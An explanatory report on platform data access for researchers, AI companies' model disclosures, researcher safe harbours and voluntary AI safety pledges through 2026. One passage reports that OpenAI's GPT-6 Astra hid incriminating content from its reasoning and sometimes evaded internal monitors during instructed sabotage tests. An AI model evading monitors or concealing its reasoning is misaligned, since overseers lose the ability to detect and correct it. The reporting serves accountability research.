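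Two rulings in 2024 limited such contract claims. Both concerned Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. Meta had been one of its customers. In January a judge ruled against Meta because its terms applied only to people using their accounts, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had been logged in when it scraped Facebook and Instagram. Meta dropped the case the following month.

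In May another judge dismissed X's suit against Bright Data for a different reason. Users own the copyright in most of what they post, and X has only a licence to use it. If X could forbid anyone to copy public posts, it would in effect have a copyright over other people's work, which conflicts with federal copyright law. The judge also found that X had not shown any harm to its servers from the scraping, so a company with evidence of such harm would have a better claim.

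Both decisions came from trial courts, so other judges need not follow them. The Meta ruling also protects only people who collect data while logged out, and such data is becoming scarcer. Facebook shows little to visitors without an account, X began to require a login for most browsing in 2023, and Reddit has said it will test the same. The NYU Ad Observer is a browser extension that works inside volunteers' accounts, so the ruling would not have helped it. The FTC's letter to Facebook supported good-faith research but gave the researchers no defence against a lawsuit.

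### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023. It alleged that the nonprofit had breached X's terms by scraping posts to measure hate speech, and had used another organisation's login to get more data from Brandwatch, a social media analysis service. X blamed the resulting reports for millions of dollars in lost advertising.

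Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* on 25 March 2024. He wrote, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He struck out the state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants end weak lawsuits over their speech early and recover their legal costs.

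The contract claim failed largely because X sought damages for the loss of advertisers, who had left because of what the center published, not because it had collected posts automatically. To recover losses caused by a publication, a company normally has to sue for defamation and prove that the publication was false, which X had not tried to do. EFF explains that the computer-crime claim failed because X had not shown a loss that the statute covers, such as damage to data or computers.

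X appealed, arguing that its claims concern unlawful access to data, not the reports, and that the center was engaged in activism, not newsgathering, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. A Berlin court rejected a similar argument that X made about Democracy Reporting International. Many nonprofits that study platforms also campaign for changes to them, so a ruling that turned on the distinction between activism and newsgathering would leave many of them open to similar claims.

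The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled by early December. One judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

Even if the center wins, researchers might still not know whether a ban on scraping binds them. The court could uphold the dismissal because X asked for the wrong kind of damages, without deciding that question. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* describes a broader argument that the institute and other civil liberties groups made to the court. They say courts should refuse to enforce terms of service when they are used to shut down public-interest research, because that use violates public policy.

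X's current terms would also make a similar suit harder to defeat. Since November 2024 they have required disputes to be heard in Texas courts, and the federal appeals court that covers Texas ruled in 2019 that the state's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal court. The charge of $15,000 per million posts, which X added at the same time, could let X avoid proving that it lost advertising. Courts can refuse to enforce such a sum if it is far above any likely loss, but a small nonprofit would have to pay lawyers to make that argument.

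### Enforcing a public promise

Companies can sometimes face legal action over promises that no law required them to make. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, which it defines as statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Only the FTC can enforce this federal rule, but state attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws.

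In 2023, dozens of states sued Meta over harm to young users, alleging in part that its regular public reports made harmful content look rare while its internal surveys found that users encountered it far more often. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a proposed $17 billion settlement with 51 attorneys general (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The sum can't be attributed to the reports alone, since the case also covered product features that allegedly encouraged compulsive use.

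The case shows that a voluntary report can create legal risk if it misleads people. But deception law does not generally require companies to publish reports, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to publish less.

Deception law is also a poor way to stop a company from ending a commitment. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then rented it out and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. It had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Gateway got into trouble because it applied the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. A platform that closes its API to new requests avoids this problem because it changes only what it will offer in future.

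Securities law similarly bars companies from making false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. More than two years after learning that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data, Facebook was still telling investors only that someone might misuse such data. Promises to researchers are harder to enforce this way because they rarely affect a company's share price.

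Many of these claims fail because the company's wording was too vague. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking its ethics rules, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting those rules. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2017 because a code of ethics describes how a company hopes people will behave and does not guarantee that they will. Twitter's 2021 statement that it was committed to supporting academic researchers has the same weakness.

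Musk's 2026 promise to publish X's algorithm every four weeks is specific enough to check, but missing the schedule would not by itself prove deception. A regulator would also have to show that the promise was misleading when Musk made it, for example because he never meant to keep it, and that it influenced X's customers. A contract would give researchers a stronger claim. If a company signed an agreement to give a university free data until 2030 and stopped in 2028, the university could sue without proving that anyone had lied.

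## What AI developers disclose about their models

When OpenAI adopted its charter in 2018, it published most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Both predictions came true. Leading AI developers now publish long reports on how their models behave and very little about how they built them.

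### OpenAI's move away from open publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August. In November, nine months after the announcement, it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

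OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, which it offered through an API from 2020, but its paper on the model gave the number of parameters, 175 billion, and the mix of sources in the training data. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing of the two reasons at the time.

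The charter's warning about publishing had mentioned only safety and security. In practice, safety and competitive motives are hard to separate, because a detail that would help a rival build a powerful model would also help someone reckless do the same. But a company that wants to protect its lead can describe its secrecy as caution, and outsiders cannot check that claim without seeing the withheld details.

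The GPT-4 report included a long system card about the model's risks, and later documents have also covered risks in more detail than training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, teenage users, cybersecurity and many other topics. Its section on training describes the data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

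### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best attempt to measure such changes across the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt for many uses. The index gives each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company discloses about its main model. In the 2025 edition, 34 of these concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to misuse.

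Two researchers separately score each indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, then settle any disagreements. Each company then sees its score and can object or supply more information. In 2025 this stage raised scores by an average of almost ten points (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Who compiled the information |
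|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies themselves, the index team for the other six |

Mistral, a French developer, had the largest drop in score between 2024 and 2025, from 55 to 18. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second-last in 2025. The index team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December.

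The 17-point fall in the average overstates how much individual companies changed. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by about six points, from 55 to 49. Most of the remaining fall came from changes in which companies were included. The five that left the index had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22.

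Even the six-point fall is uncertain, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team added 55 new ones and revised the rest, often making them stricter. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have, so it could lose the point without disclosing any less than before.

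Scores also depend on who compiles the information. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, against 25 for those the team had to research itself. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains part of the fall in its score. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

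Individual disclosures are better evidence of a real decline. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Neither company disclosed the same information about its 2025 model. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of requests the model should refuse. For Llama 4, Wan and colleagues found neither a technical report nor a similar list.

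Companies told the index team why they withheld information. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with a model's size and design, could help competitors copy its approach and help attackers find weaknesses. The index team adds that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, a reason companies rarely volunteer.

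IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but IBM is a less useful example for OpenAI or Google. It put the total cost of the model it submitted at $10 million, and it sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. A developer that has spent far more on a model has more to lose by explaining how it built it.

### Late and missing system cards in 2025

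By 2025, system cards had become a normal part of a major model release, and several companies had pledged to publish them. Three of those companies released models without a system card that year.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March and promoted it as its most capable model. Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no model card because the release was "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google had broken its public commitments.

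Google published a six-page model card in mid-April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its information on safety tests "meager". Google told Fortune that it had not reneged on anything and would publish more with the final version of the model. It released the longer report in late June, three months after the model became available to the public but only days after declaring the final version ready.

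That August, a group of British lawmakers complained about Google's delay in publishing the test results, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google replied that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model, which did not address the delay. The "experimental" label was also a weak justification, because it might excuse a delay for a model limited to a few hundred testers, but anyone could use this one.

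OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was "not a frontier model", according to *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*. OpenAI had a better case than Google, because it published a system card for its more capable o3 model, released the same week, and a company could reasonably concentrate its reporting on the models most likely to be dangerous. But GPT-4.1 outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, and OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier models.

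xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although Elon Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. xAI was publishing cards by September, when it released xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). It may not have kept this up. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a software vendor's list, gives "no formal card" for the later Grok 4.20, though a vendor could have missed one.

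Google improved its reporting after the criticism. The card for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, is dated 18 November 2025, the day Google released the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards. The criticism may have prompted the change, but publishing on time also gets easier once a company has a routine for it.

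### Reports published in autumn 2026

The three leading American developers published substantial safety documents in autumn 2026. Anthropic released a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, has separate sections on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, testing by outsiders, and whether the model can detect that it is being tested.

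These documents include findings that are unfavorable to the companies that publish them. For example, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company's monitoring depends partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Astra was better at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

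Companies also correct the cards after publication. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a test of medical answers because it had set the test up wrongly, and it recorded the correction in a public change log. Anthropic changed its June card for Claude Fable 5 within two days of publication, including the description of the limits on using the model to develop other AI models. Without a dated log, a reader returning to the card could not tell that the text had changed.

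The results in a long model card can still be hard to check. The June card is 319 pages long, according to one review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In 2025 Wan and colleagues found that IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of a model's risks. None of the companies adequately disclosed how many test questions had also appeared in the training data. Such overlap can inflate a model's scores.

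The companies also choose what to test, so two equally long cards can cover different dangers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers. It records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, which is good practice, but tested only for biological risks, not chemical ones.

Coverage of new models still has gaps. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Nearly two weeks later, Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, had an entry for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Carbon. Google may have covered Carbon in another document.

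The 2026 documents are also weaker evidence of voluntary openness than earlier ones, because California now has a transparency law for frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reviews the law's first year. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not publishing promised risk assessments, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

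### Open weights

A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It can take the file off its website or change the licence for future downloads, but anyone with a copy can still study the model's internal calculations and retrain it.

In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

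Meta then made open release its policy. In a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers wanted models that they could adapt and that no supplier could take away, and that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He said Meta could afford to give its models away because, unlike OpenAI, it did not make its money by selling access to them.

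The commercial argument depended on Meta's business staying the same. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing the new safety concerns that superintelligence would raise. In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without its weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta now decides model by model whether to release weights, and has made no promise about the next one.

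Meta's documentation, by contrast, became more detailed. Fortune had criticised the thin model card for Llama 4, whose weights were open. For Muse Spark, Meta published a separate Safety & Preparedness Report, one of the documents Samadi examines in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. The report gave researchers a fuller account of Meta's own tests, but because Muse Spark's weights were not open, they could not run their own tests on the model without Meta's permission.

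Other developers have moved both toward and away from releasing model weights. The index scored Mistral on an open-weight model in 2024 and on a closed one in 2025. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2. Google still releases the weights of its Gemma models, including Gemma 4 in 2026, but keeps those of its Gemini models private. A company that opens its smaller models and sells access to its best ones gets much of the goodwill that comes with openness while losing few sales.

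Releasing a model's weights does not show what data the developer used or how it trained the model. Among open-weight developers on the 2025 index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, averaged about 30.

Downloadable model weights are the most durable form of disclosure for research that someone may need to repeat. A scientist who studied Llama 2 in 2023 can give a colleague the same file in 2033, whatever Meta's policy is then, although few people will still use the model.

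### Access programmes and retired models

Researchers who study closed models usually have to pay for an API like any other customer, though some companies give them free credits. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer, disclosed how outsiders could apply. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed how many people had received more specialised access.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' researcher access programmes cannot replace independent access because they have too little money, represent only part of the research community and are not independent of the companies' interests. A company that chooses who gets free access can favour researchers whose questions it likes, and applicants may avoid awkward questions even if it never does so.

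Researchers can also lose access when a company retires a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing computer code. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that around a hundred academic papers had used it. After researchers protested, OpenAI said it would keep Codex available through its research access programme.

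Suppose a team reports that a model gives dangerous medical advice in 8% of its answers, and a second team repeats the study on a newer model a year later and gets 3%. If the company has retired the original model, nobody can tell whether the first team made a mistake or the newer model is safer.

Companies can cause the same confusion by updating a model without changing its name. In 2025, six of the 13 companies on the index did not disclose how they numbered and retired versions. OpenAI warned in the Astra card that its figures for older models might come from later versions of those models, and so might differ from the figures it published at launch.

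In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that retiring models limits research on them. The promise is unusually specific about how long it will last, and storing the weights costs little compared with running the models for customers. Preserving them keeps it possible to repeat old studies, but Anthropic did not promise to let outsiders use the preserved models.

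### The proposed safe harbour for testing

Anyone testing a model for dangerous behaviour has to ask it for things it should refuse. A researcher might try hundreds of ways to get instructions for making a poison, and this looks like misuse to an automated filter. AI companies' terms of service often forbid such requests, and companies can suspend the accounts of people who make them.

Reid Southen, a film artist who later co-wrote the proposal with Longpre, lost access to Midjourney, an image generator, after showing that it could produce close copies of film scenes. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers fear suspension or legal action for testing models in good faith. X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate had already given people who study technology companies reason to take the legal risk seriously.

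In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them, or by giving them a fair appeal if they are suspended.

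The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that researchers would, in return, have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. The company would have to honour the arrangement even when the research exposed it to criticism. Software companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws.

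Companies reasonably object that criminals could claim to be researchers. Independent vetting would help, but it would exclude some people with no institution behind them, as the Meta Content Library's application process does. A legal promise alone would be simpler, because a company could still block suspicious accounts while agreeing not to sue anyone who turned out to be acting in good faith.

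A safe harbour would also have limits. A company can promise not to sue, but it cannot bind prosecutors or copyright owners. If the company alone decides who acted in good faith, a critical researcher still has reason to worry. The company could also withdraw the promise later, though researchers who had relied on it would have a strong argument that it still protected tests they ran while it was in force.

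## AI companies' voluntary safety pledges

AI companies have also promised, for example, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and hold back any model they cannot make safe. A broken promise is harder to spot here than when a company closes an API, because nobody outside the company loses a tool. The first evidence therefore often comes from a rewritten policy or a former employee.

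### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of the results, scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments.

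| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models to find dangers, with help from outside experts | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights from theft and leaks | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
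| Provenance | Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study and reduce harms such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Society's challenges | Apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The text did not assign anyone to check whether they did. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a model that only matched GPT-4 was not covered. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

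In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Samsung, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu as well as the main American companies. They agreed that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise goes further than anything in the White House text, although each company sets its own thresholds.

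### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to secure model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company had suitable cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

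The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. No company met all 30 indicators.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a score of zero in the text but 100% in the table. Either average is the lowest for any of the eight pledges. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators without disclosing much that would help someone steal the weights.

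The 92% score for provenance overstates how well companies did, because those that make no audio or image models had nothing to label and automatically received full marks. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

The public reporting score also combines very different kinds of disclosure. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for publishing safety evaluations.

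The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The two-month gap can hardly explain this difference, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the first group's existing practices better. The individual scores support this explanation. Inflection signed in July and scored 37%, the same as several September signatories. The other six July signatories were the six highest scorers, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on AI safety. Signing early therefore mattered less than being one of the large developers whose practices the White House had in mind.

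A company could score low without breaking its commitments, because only the public reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. One that guarded its model weights carefully but said nothing about it would score zero. A high score can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of abuse material.

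The study cannot show how durable the commitments were, because it scored each company only once. A company that started paying outsiders to find flaws in 2024 and stopped in January 2025 would have received full credit. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show which practices the pledge caused. Wang and colleagues recommend that, about six months after signing such a pledge, companies publish a report on what they have done. They praise Anthropic's existing web page, which matches its actions to its various commitments, as a model for the other companies.

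### What the Seoul signatories published

The Seoul commitments produced safety frameworks that outsiders could read, but not every signatory had one. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted only 12 companies with safety frameworks in March 2026. Sixteen companies had signed in Seoul, so at least four of them had no framework a year after the deadline.

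The frameworks are often thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means that much of the shortfall is in practices another AI company already follows. But the criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score 20% and still have kept its promise to publish a framework.

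The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of powerful AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies got a D or lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI systems more capable than people. The grades reflect experts' judgement of current practice, including matters that no company had promised to address.

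Sixty British lawmakers also relied on the Seoul commitments when they complained about Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in an open letter organised by PauseAI. The companies that signed the commitments had promised to be open about how they carried them out, but the text did not say how soon after a release they had to publish anything. This left Google some room to deny that it had broken its word. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it and to set a timetable for its safety reports, which would have closed gaps in the pledge.

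### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, led the team. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The pledge was unusually concrete, and it committed an expensive resource that other teams at the company wanted.

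Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team in reporting that the team had never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has never published figures showing how much computing power the team received.

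The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A company that has secured 100 units of computing power and promises 20 of them to safety could later buy another 900 and keep its promise with 2% of the total. The reports suggest that OpenAI did not provide even the promised share of its July 2023 computing power, and the team lasted ten months of the planned four years.

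Wang and colleagues' scores do not reflect any of this because OpenAI made the 20% promise separately from the White House commitments. OpenAI could therefore come first in their ranking seven months after disbanding the team.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI graded the risks of each model and could release only models with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below". The post-mitigation score measured the risk that remained once safeguards were in place.

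In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework, adding that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, tell the public about the adjustment, and make sure the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

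The conditions limit when OpenAI can use the clause, and its promise to announce any change gives outsiders something to check. But OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions. The clause also lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI has to be. If two companies have such clauses and each believes the other lowered its safeguards first, both can lower theirs while following their own rules.

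### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The original wording required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models improved faster than the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

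Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception, which later became broader. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers believed that the commitment was firm.

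Anthropic also made smaller changes to its policy. In its record of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026), the company admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the same month it began applying its next level of security, it excluded more kinds of insider from the list of thieves that level had to stop. A company that writes its own standard can narrow it just before having to meet it, although the public log lets outsiders see the change.

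On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer commits it to pause.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause training and release | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Effect of competitors | Could lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them | Will try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar |
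| When AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | Show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate requirement |
| Overall risk assessment | Not a regular publication | Public Risk Report every three to six months |

The new policy also includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of targets with dates. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) calls the targets "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" and says they are not hard commitments.

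Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue they were safe, but passing did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly.

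The remaining reason was cost. Anthropic said it had been able to afford its existing safeguards, but might be unable on its own to meet the requirements for more capable models. It cited a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

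The timing weakens Anthropic's case in one respect. The old policy required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own once that model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, which is reached if AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic had in the meantime addressed the risk in a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, but the change meant that a model reaching the old threshold would no longer oblige it to show that it had dealt with the risk.

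Anthropic's new policy dropped a promise about its conduct but gives outsiders more information about that conduct. Its Risk Reports cover some unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally and explain why it decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund know of no other leading developer that does this in a structured way. They were critical of the policy at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

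Anthropic has also met some of its new targets. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards, almost three months early. It had promised that the system would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. Anthropic set this target and judged the result itself, so meeting it is better evidence of continued effort than of safety.

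Anthropic brought version 3.4 of its policy into effect on 8 July 2026, the fourth revision in less than five months. Some revisions strengthened the policy. For example, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, ask for outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

### Access for outside evaluators

Some outsiders can test models before release, which reduces the need for companies to grade themselves. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. Of the 16 companies Wang and colleagues scored, only these two got credit for sharing information with the government. Developers also invite private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help.

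When outsiders test an AI model, the company that developed it usually sets the terms. METR tested GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR said that this condition did not apply to any other report on its website. Readers cannot tell whether the approval requirement affected the report.

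Version 3.0 requires an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports only if the model could replace or greatly speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security, and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public report. Reviewers would see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Anthropic said in February 2026 that none of its models yet required a review, though it was running trials.

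In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to this and that the evaluators had started work. An evaluator inside a company can examine how it trains a model and what its staff worry about, which nobody can learn by querying an API.

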